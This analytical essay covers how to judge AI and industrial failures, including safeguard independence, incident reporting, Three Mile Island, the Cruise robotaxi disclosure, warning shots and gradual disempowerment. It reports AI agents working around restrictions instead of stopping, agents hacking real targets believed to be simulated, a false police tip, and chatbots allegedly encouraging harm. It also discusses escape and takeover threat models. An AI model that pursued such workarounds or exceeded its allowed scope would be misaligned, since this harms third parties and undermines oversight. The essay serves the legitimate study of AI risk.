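Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. At the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin in 1975, tiny resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency pumps, two electric and one steam-driven. If each pump had had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would have failed together only one time in a million. The NRC estimated that, given the event, the chance of core damage was about 3%.

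Even a small chance of a shared failure can account for most of the total risk. In the hospital example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a faulty update disables the filter and the monitor and also hides the change from the pharmacist. The total risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the update. Improving the filter would then barely reduce the risk. AI safeguards may be especially prone to shared failures, because a company may build an agent and its monitor from the same model, and both may then overlook the same danger.

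The four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how one error can weaken several safeguards at once. All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error connected Claude to the internet while its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. The error removed the barrier around the test and gave Claude a reason to treat real targets as imaginary. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. The models kept their safety training, as Anthropic noted in July, so their own judgement was one of the few protections left. In one of the first three incidents, a model stopped when it realised its target was a real organisation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

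An analyst who had treated the network barrier, the instructions and the model's caution as independent would have badly underestimated the risk. The errors also went undetected for months. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that found them until July 23. The fourth happened in January but was not found until August, because the first search had missed its transcripts.

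### Paths that nobody drew

An event tree contains only the paths that somebody thought of. This is a problem for power plants too. The NRC says one purpose of the precursor programme is to check the main accident paths in its risk models against what happens in practice. When an event does not fit the plant's model, the analysts change the model.

AI agents make the problem worse because, unlike a blocked pipe, they can look for new paths themselves. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about.

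For such a system, a safeguard's failure rate depends partly on what the agent does after its first attempt fails. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts. If an agent makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. A tester who let the agent try only once would report 10%. The analyst should therefore record what the agent did after a safeguard blocked it, and treat a new route as a reason to redraw the tree.

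### Incidents that nobody reports

Comparing one large near miss with many small ones is reliable only if people report both. Suppose the hospital records every near miss that reaches the pharmacist but only one in ten of the changes the filter blocks. The forty recorded incidents then represent 400 real ones, and their combined risk is 33% instead of 4%, enough to outweigh the near miss.

American nuclear plants must by law report certain events, but public collections of AI incidents depend mostly on the press. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that had gathered more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since November 2020. She warns that it over-represents cases that grab attention or fit current public debates. It also leaves out harms that do not occur as separate incidents, such as the effect on pupils of relying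 too heavily on AI. Journalists will seldom hear of a near miss that a company's own safeguards stopped. Mint reports that an AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspected leading companies had had other incidents that remained undetected or undisclosed.

A rise in recorded incidents can therefore mean more failures, better detection or greater interest from journalists. The database added 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, but an analyst cannot turn this number into a failure rate without knowing both how much people used AI and what share of failures they reported.

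### Severity scales in laws and databases

Most official definitions of a serious AI incident depend on the harm done. The definition in the European Union's AI Act covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A dangerous prescription would qualify if it killed the patient, but probably not if a pharmacist caught it at the last moment.

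California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models goes slightly further. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. No one has to be hurt, but most ordinary near misses would still fall outside the definition.

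Nuclear regulators use a scale that gives more weight to near misses. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates events from 0 to 7, based on the state of a plant's safeguards as well as any harm to people or release of radiation. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. No radiation escaped, but the event was rated 3, the level for a near accident in which no safeguards remain. The NRC estimated that the damage raised the probability of core damage by 6 × 10⁻³.

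An AI incident record could likewise separate the harm done from the risk of something worse. Where the failure rates are unknown, it could at least list which safeguards failed, which held, which nobody tested, and how long the fault lasted before anyone noticed. The false police tip would then have a low rating for harm and an uncertain one for risk, with a note that a spam filter outside Anthropic's control stopped it.

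## Judge a failure by what it led people to change

A failure that does little damage can still be pivotal if it leads people to change a law, a product or the way a company works. By most accounts, the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but within months the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began scoring near misses. But a review group had recommended such a programme in 1978, so the accident may only have brought the programme forward. An analyst who judges failures by the response to them has to ask whether each change would have happened anyway.

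### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the US Congress. Kingdon pictured problems, proposed solutions and the political mood as three streams that mostly run separately. Policy can change during the short periods when someone joins them.

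In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) restates a narrower definition from his earlier work. A potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell until later how much it changed the agenda. In his studies, he looked at the two years after each event.

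His cases suggest that a response is most likely when there are visible victims, a clear cause, an organised group that wants change, and a ready proposal. Television showed the victims of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, birds and sea mammals covered in oil. Oil companies became less willing to appear before Congress, and avoided mentioning the spill when they did. The accident at Three Mile Island did no visible damage, and the nuclear industry testified readily, presenting it as proof that its backup systems worked.

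Harm also attracts more attention when it is concentrated. Kingdon observed that a plane crash has more political effect than many separate car accidents, although flying is safer. Two crashes close together have an even greater effect, because the second makes the first look less like a fluke.

After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Americans disagreed about the cause, blaming guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Congress passed measures that were within its powers and politically feasible, mainly harsher penalties and funding for school security. An event can thus create pressure to act while other constraints determine what is done.

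Organised groups matter because they compete over what an event means. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after disasters and industrial accidents, groups often tried to widen the debate or contain it. Groups that want change have to move quickly because delay helps their opponents.

An existing proposal can become law before anyone has studied the causes of a failure. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not start work until more than a year after they happened.

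Birkland once assumed that focusing events teach people about the real causes of a problem. He now considers that account incomplete, because more attention does not necessarily bring more agreement. In his revised view, an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but cannot create a policy by itself. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a bill was written before the failure. If it was, the failure may explain why the bill passed that year, but not most of its contents.

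### Three Mile Island and the fall in reactor orders

The yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* offer a simple check on the common belief that the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 ended the growth of American nuclear power.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 | 49 |
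| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 2 |

Orders fell by 90% between the first two periods, before the accident. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and only 2 in 1978, so there were almost no new orders left for the accident to stop. About 43% of all cancellations through 2003 also came before 1979.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, offer several other explanations. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year by the end of the decade. Utilities usually aimed for 15–20% spare capacity, but had 35% by 1975. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made slow, expensive projects very hard to finance. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had no comparable accident.

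Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the accident much more weight in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They accept the point about early cancellations, which Hultman and Koomey (2013) had repeated, but note that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with 3 before the accident. They also estimate that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident, using a weighted mix of other countries (a *synthetic control*) to represent what would have happened.

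That estimate is hard to accept. Reactors took at least about five years to build, so the collapse in orders after 1974 would have reduced the number completed in the 1980s even without the accident at Three Mile Island. In a comparison with countries that had kept ordering reactors, this delayed effect could look like a result of the accident.

The construction permits are better evidence that the accident mattered. By the end of 1978, utilities had ordered 259 reactors and regulators had issued permits for 175 of them. Utilities had also cancelled 53 orders, so at least 31 of the 84 reactors without permits were still waiting for one. Regulators issued only two more permits for reactors in this group. High interest rates and weak demand affected the same projects in the same years, so the permits do not prove that the accident stopped them. But Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety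 rules raised costs and delayed plants under construction. The accident was therefore probably not pivotal for the end of new orders, but it may have been for some of the reactors already planned or under construction.

### The Cruise collision and what the company disclosed

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). According to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

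Cruise later published the findings of two firms it had hired. One of them, the engineering firm Exponent, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car pulled over partly because a mapping error kept it from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane.

Cruise's first press statement left out the dragging because the staff involved did not yet know about it. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew. Cruise briefed several government agencies that day, and the accounts of those meetings conflict. The DMV reported that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise mentioned no further movement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that poor internet connections probably disrupted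 playback in three meetings. The staff had decided to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves.

In both accounts, Cruise did not describe the dragging to the officials in words. The DMV learned about it from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Fortune (2024) reported that early communications with some regulators described only the car's first stop.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators in the meetings. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted in November 2024 that it gave federal regulators a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence their investigation. The charge concerned a written report, not the meetings, but the admission makes an innocent explanation of the whole episode less convincing.

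| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| Late October 2023 | Cruise pauses its driverless service nationwide |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigns |
| December 2023 | Nine more people leave, including senior managers, and Cruise cuts nearly a quarter of its staff |
| September 2024 | Federal safety regulators fine Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports |
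| November 2024 | Cruise admits the false report and agrees to pay $500,000 |
| December 10, 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

### The dragging or the handling of it

The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. It judged that Cruise's cars were unsafe for the public, because the car had moved with a person underneath, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. An analyst can separate the two by imagining the events with one part changed at a time.

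In the first alternative, the software classifies the impact correctly and the car stays where it stopped. Cruise would then have had no dragging to leave out of its briefings, so neither of the DMV's reasons would have applied. The dragging was therefore almost 100% necessary for the suspension.

In the second alternative, the car still drags the woman, but Cruise describes everything the next morning. The DMV might have suspended the permits anyway, since its first reason concerned only the car's behaviour. But when a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had asked the company only to halve its fleet. An analyst might guess that full disclosure would have prevented the suspension in 60 of 100 histories, with a plausible range of 30 to 80. Cruise's handling of the disclosure would then be about 60% necessary for the suspension.

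Quinn Emanuel put more weight on the handling and called the suspension a direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff. This conclusion deserves some caution because, as Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and it was easier for both to blame managers who had left than the technology. Smith is also very critical of the handling, and argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

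Other consequences have clearer causes. The recall corrected the software, so the dragging alone led to it. Cruise attributed the nine departures in December to its poor response to the incident. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) describes a fine for reports that left out the dragging, so honest reports would have avoided the fine.

### Cruise, the rules and the robotaxi industry

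The incident was clearly pivotal for Cruise's driverless service in the months that followed. Driverless rides stopped within days, and nothing suggests that Cruise had planned to stop them. Earlier failures may have made the DMV less patient. The Drive (2023) described a series of malfunctions, traffic blockages and collisions involving driverless test vehicles, but those had only led to a smaller fleet.

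It is harder to judge whether the incident led to GM's withdrawal fourteen months later. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, so the incident had not led it to withdraw by then. In announcing its decision, GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand the business, as well as growing competition. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* adds that GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving.

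These explanations are partly tied to the incident. Cruise's main rival was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* noted that Waymo was expanding into more cities as GM withdrew. Cruise had by then spent over a year without a driverless service, so the suspension caused part of the competitive pressure. The incident very probably made GM exit sooner. Whether GM would otherwise still be running robotaxis in late 2026 is close to a guess, because the losses would have continued.

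The incident had most of the features that should make a regulatory response likely. A person had been injured, and an organised critic, San Francisco's government, had a proposal ready. It had already asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, to require companies to meet safety standards before expanding. On the day of the suspension, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) renewed the call to reverse unlimited expansion.

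In March 2024, however, the commission allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. One likely reason is that Cruise's conduct gave regulators grounds to act against Cruise alone. If Cruise had been open about the dragging, people might have asked more often whether any driverless car can recognise a person trapped underneath it. California did pass a law in 2024 that lets police issue notices when driverless cars break traffic rules, but it addressed an older complaint. The DMV suspended Cruise under rules it already had, so the incident was not pivotal for the basic system of regulation.

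The incident did not stop the growth of robotaxis either. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the cars, and Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas that September. We cannot tell from these figures how fast the industry would have grown without the incident. But Waymo was already operating in San Francisco when Cruise stopped, so the city had a replacement driverless taxi service almost immediately. The incident probably affected which companies led the industry more than whether it grew.

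### The dispute over warning shots

A *warning shot* is a limited AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger and may lead them to act. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect such failures to bring regulation. Governments find it hard to act on a danger nobody has seen, and a failure would give politicians an actual event to respond to. It would also show people who were already worried that others shared their concern.

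Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster will not prompt change on its own. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and causes several thousand deaths. The deaths are first reported one hospital at a time and attributed to a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and those still paying attention disagree about what it means. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she already had firm ideas about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation.

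*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that how people respond to a disaster depends mainly on what they were already prepared to do. The COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although some experts had warned about such research for years and a laboratory leak was a possible cause. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. A prepared response therefore may not address the cause of the disaster.

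According to the supplement, this is likely to be a particular problem for AI, because a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to react, so any warning would come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used that weaker system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI for defence. People might then draw the wrong lesson even if everyone agreed that AI had helped to cause the disaster.

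Preparing for a shocking AI failure could make it much more likely that the failure leads to a law. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a failure each year, and that one in ten leads to a law without preparation, but four in ten do if a draft law and organised supporters are already in place. Over five years, the chance of at least one law is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% without preparation and 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34% with it. Preparation more than triples the chance in this example, but a law remains unlikely, so campaigners who rely only on a future shock would probably be disappointed even if they prepared.

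The claim that preparation decides whether a failure leads to change is hard to disprove. When a failure brings no law, defenders of the claim can say that people were not prepared enough. To test it, an analyst has to record how prepared people were before the failure, for example whether a bill existed, who supported it and how many votes it had. COVID-19 is a difficult case for the claim, because experts had already prepared the argument against risky virus research and it still did not prevail globally.

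### What followed AI failures in 2025 and 2026

Some recent failures closely resemble the warning shots people once imagined. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which prompted the review in which Anthropic found the false police tip. That review was a useful response, but it came from another AI company, not a legislature. Neither incident centred on an injured person, and neither was easy to explain in a sentence.

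Harm to chatbot users has produced a stronger legal response. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. In January 2025 a California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots, and it became law that October. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software.

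In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death that April. The case drew wide attention and may have helped the bill through its final votes in the legislature. But the state senate had already passed the bill in June, so the lawsuit cannot be why it was introduced. The lawsuit is easier to connect to OpenAI's parental controls, which the company announced within days and released a month later.

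State governments then began to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). By then, OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

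These cases resemble Kingdon's car accidents more than his plane crash, because the harm was spread over many people and many months. The accumulation of cases helped make the cause clearer. In any one case, a company can argue that a user's other problems were to blame. But if there were only a 30% chance in each of twelve independent cases that the chatbot contributed to the harm, the chance that it contributed to none of them would be 0.7¹² ≈ 1.4%. This calculation overstates the evidence if the cases are all misleading in the same way, for example because lawyers chose the most persuasive ones, but it shows why a state might wait for a pattern before suing.

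The states could also sue under existing laws against misleading consumers. So there were visible victims, an increasingly clear cause, organised parents and officials, and a legal tool ready to use. This fits the view that preparation matters. But the suits concern children's safety and a company's claims about its product, and winning them would not necessarily limit the development of more powerful AI.

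No single death or complaint looks pivotal for the state suits, since removing any one of the later cases would have left many others. The earliest cases may have had more influence, because they showed other families that they could sue and gave lawyers arguments to reuse. If so, counting every case equally would understate the influence of the first few.

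## Test whether the outcome built up gradually

No single complaint about chatbots stands out as the cause of the state lawsuits against OpenAI. But when a build-up ends in a sudden crash or blackout, the event just before it seems like the obvious cause, even if the outcome was already developing.

### A trigger at the end of a slow decline

Suppose a power company relies more on AI agents each month. Its *resilience* (its ability to absorb a disruption and recover) starts at 100 points. It loses 5 points a month as experienced staff leave and regains 3 by training new ones. At 40 points, too few people can run the grid by hand, so the power supply fails when the agents make a mistake.

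months until failure = (100 − 40) ÷ (5 − 3) = 30

Now suppose a cyberattack in month 20 reduces the company's resilience by 20 points. Resilience has already fallen to 60, so the attack takes it to 40 and the supply fails at once. An investigator might well blame the attack, but it only brought the failure forward by ten months. The same attack in month 5 would also have led to failure in month 20. It would have left resilience at 70, and the company would have lost another 30 points over the next 15 months, by which time hardly anyone would have connected the failure with the attack. An attack in month 25 would have brought the failure forward by only five months, but it would have looked just as decisive.

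The rate of repair matters more than the timing of the attack:

| Points regained each month | Failure without an attack | Failure with an attack in month 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Month 30 | Month 20 |
| 4 | Month 60 | Month 40 |
| 5 | Never | Never |
| 3, plus 1 for every 10 points below 100 | Never | Never |
| 3, minus 1 for every 20 points below 100 | Month 19 | Month 19 |

If repair equals loss, the attack takes resilience from 100 to 80 and nothing fails. In the last two rows, repair depends on the damage. If the company trains more people as it notices the decline, resilience settles at about 80 points and the company can survive the attack. If the decline also makes the company lose its trainers, the supply fails before the attack.

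The reading date matters here too. With 3 points of repair a month, the supply would not have failed by month 24 without the attack, but the attack made no difference to whether it would fail by month 36.

### When a late action could have stopped it

Capoccia and Kelemen do not count a tipping point as a critical juncture, because the outcome becomes steadily more likely. Most of the power company's decline fits this description. The company could have ended the decline in any of the first 29 months by raising repair to 5 points. Missing the chance in month 10 hardly mattered, because it had the same chance in month 11.

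Month 29 is different because the company cannot make up later for failing to act then. Suppose its board votes that month on a training programme that would start immediately, and rejects it by one vote. The programme would have held resilience at 42 points, and the supply would not have failed. The vote was therefore pivotal, even though the decline had lasted more than two years.

As with any counterfactual, a last-minute rescue counts for this exception only if people came close to choosing it and it would have prevented the outcome at least until the reading date. A single gain of 20 points in month 29, for example, would not count, because it would have postponed the failure by only ten months.

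The risk of failure doesn't have to rise steadily either. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of an attack that lowers resilience by 20 points. While resilience is above 60, the first such attack cannot cause an immediate failure, but from month 20 onwards it always does. The monthly chance of a sudden failure therefore jumps from zero to 5% in month 20, even though resilience falls by 2 points that month, as it does every month.

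### Decisive and accumulative risks from AI

People who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive, disagree about whether a catastrophe would come suddenly or build up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a goal nobody intended. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a trigger causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

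| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, to almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Development | Each gain in the system's power makes the next easier | Disruptions reinforce one another, and society recovers less well from each |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, distrust prevents countries from working together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

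Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest. To find out how much the build-up contributed, an analyst would have to ask whether the same attack would also have caused collapse in 2025. If so, the scenario is closer to a decisive catastrophe than it appears.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports only half of her reply, because the disruption spread quickly but did not cause an irreversible collapse.

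Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh responds that this complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. She leaves estimating the critical thresholds to later work. Until someone does, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a decade without a catastrophe could mean either that society is coping or that the damage is still building up.

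Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people notice harm and resist it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A widely believed forecast of disaster could then help prevent it.

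Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. But Kasirzadeh's scenario contains no successful resistance, and resistance can make a large difference. In the power company example, the supply never fails if damage leads to more repair, but it fails in month 19 if damage reduces repair. Resistance may still be too weak to change the outcome. Jedlička accepts that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

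A weakening system may also give no warning. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh illustrates this with the 2008 financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank in difficulty could borrow from others, its problems did not lead to stricter rules. If the danger from AI is accumulative, the first serious accident may come only after the system has become fragile, so people who expect an accident to bring regulation may be disappointed.

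Central banks use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. If the power company simulated a loss of 20 points every month, it would first fail the test in month 20, which would give it ten months to act, provided no real attack came first.

### Gradual disempowerment

A build-up can also cause harm without a trigger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI improved slowly and no AI system tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For more than a century, about 60% of economic output in the United States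 has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of this work, institutions could prosper without keeping people healthy, educated or content.

Competition would push companies and governments to let AI make more decisions. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to faster rivals, and governments would face similar pressure from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and are often less attentive to them.

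Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People still have money to spend, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and they depend on its payments.

The economy could grow quickly throughout this process, so ordinary statistics might not reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of output, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. If labour's share fell by 1 percentage point a year, it would take 30 years to halve, and no single year would stand out. They do not say where the tipping points lie.

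*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and could tax AI systems, so wealth and power would probably collect in a few hands. The essay rates the loss of power by all humans about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). This estimate assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what they want.

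The essay also argues that a slow process would leave time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. But the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues is that people would become less able to respond. Workers cannot gain much by striking if nobody needs their labor, and a government with automated police has less to fear from protests. The essay's argument is more convincing for the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies, who would still have the means to change course. Everyone else might not, so the outcome the essay expects would still be a severe loss of control for most people.

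### Remove one event, then many

To test whether an outcome built up gradually, an analyst can imagine removing one event and ask whether the outcome still happens. If no staff had left the power company in month 12, the supply would still have failed, but in month 33 instead of month 30. The analyst then imagines removing many events at once. If half as many staff had left every month, repairs would have exceeded losses and the supply would not have failed. A gradual build-up should show this pattern, where the outcome did not depend on any single event but did depend on a large group of them.

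The first half of the test can mislead when used alone. Two merged fires that could each have destroyed a house would pass it, although they are not a gradual build-up. The opposite mistake, rejecting a real build-up, can happen exactly at a threshold. When volunteers receive one more bug report than they can check, each report has the highest possible degree of responsibility for the backlog. An analyst can avoid this mistake by checking what happens if slightly more reports arrive, or if a similar number arrive the next day.

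A build-up can also result from decisions that were each reasonable. Suppose a regulator rejects any AI system that adds more than 1% to the chance of a disaster. A hundred systems that each carry an independent risk of 0.1% would all pass, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, which advises against policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, does not solve this problem, because someone still has to choose whether to apply it to each system or to all of them together.

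### Compare smaller and larger doses

If many small causes add up, more of them should usually produce more of the outcome, a pattern researchers call *dose-response*. Suppose 4% of people who rarely use chatbots lose touch with their friends within a year, compared with 6% of moderate users and 11% of heavy users. This would fit a build-up, but it would not prove that chatbots caused the isolation, because lonely people may use them more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point and adds that both explanations could be true. Following the same people for longer would help separate the two explanations, and an experiment that asked a random half of the users to cut back would do so better.

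The number of messages may also be a poor measure of the dose. Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a tester who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But the assistant remembers which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them. The same number of conversations on unrelated subjects might do no harm.

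An average effect close to zero could also hide serious harm to a minority. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others, and little difference for the rest. But if researchers split a sample into many groups, some groups will seem to suffer harm by chance, so researchers should choose the groups before they look at the results.

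Thresholds can also hide gradual change. The power company supplies electricity normally for 29 months, so a chart of blackouts against staff losses would show no relationship until the end. An analyst has to measure whatever is declining, such as the number of trained staff or a bank's reserves, as well as the final outcome.

These methods could test some claims about accumulative risk from AI. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), for example, argues that less widely shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could polarise societies and eventually contribute to a catastrophe. Researchers could check whether polarisation has grown more in regions where AI has displaced more workers, although they cannot observe the catastrophe itself.

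### Measure how much the largest events contribute

Suppose two companies each lose $10 million a year to mistakes by AI agents. The first has 1,000 mistakes that cost $10,000 each. The second has one that costs $6 million and 999 that cost about $4,000 each. Preventing the ten most expensive mistakes would save the first company 1% of its losses and the second about 60%. The first company's losses are clearly cumulative, but the second has good reason to investigate its $6 million mistake.

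Some kinds of loss roughly follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an event costs more than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). If *α* is greater than 1, the most expensive fraction *q* of events accounts for this share of the total:

share of total = *q*^(1 − 1/*α*)

With an *α* of 3, the most expensive 1% of events cause about 5% of the losses. The share rises to 22% with an *α* of 1.5 and to 66% with an *α* of 1.1. When *α* is close to 1, a few years of records can be badly misleading because the worst events are so rare that they may not have happened yet.

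These shares apply only to the losses. To explain why a company's managers took their agents offline, an analyst should measure how each mistake affected the managers, even if this is much harder than adding up costs.

### Look for safeguards that eroded

A gradual build-up may also show in how an organisation treats its own safeguards. The sociologist Barry Turner used the term *incubation period* for the time before a disaster when warning signs accumulate but people overlook or misread them. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared public inquiries into three disasters. In each, organisations had held rigid beliefs, concentrated on a distracting problem and neglected complaints from outsiders. One was the collapse of a heap of coal waste onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, which killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. Three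 years earlier, a local official had warned in writing about the danger to the school.

*Disaster Incubation* traces the term to Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* and emphasises that the causes interact as well as accumulate. According to *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of slides in Portuguese, Turner and Nick Pidgeon later defined a disaster partly as the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. An analyst can therefore ask whether those precautions had stopped working before the trigger occurred.

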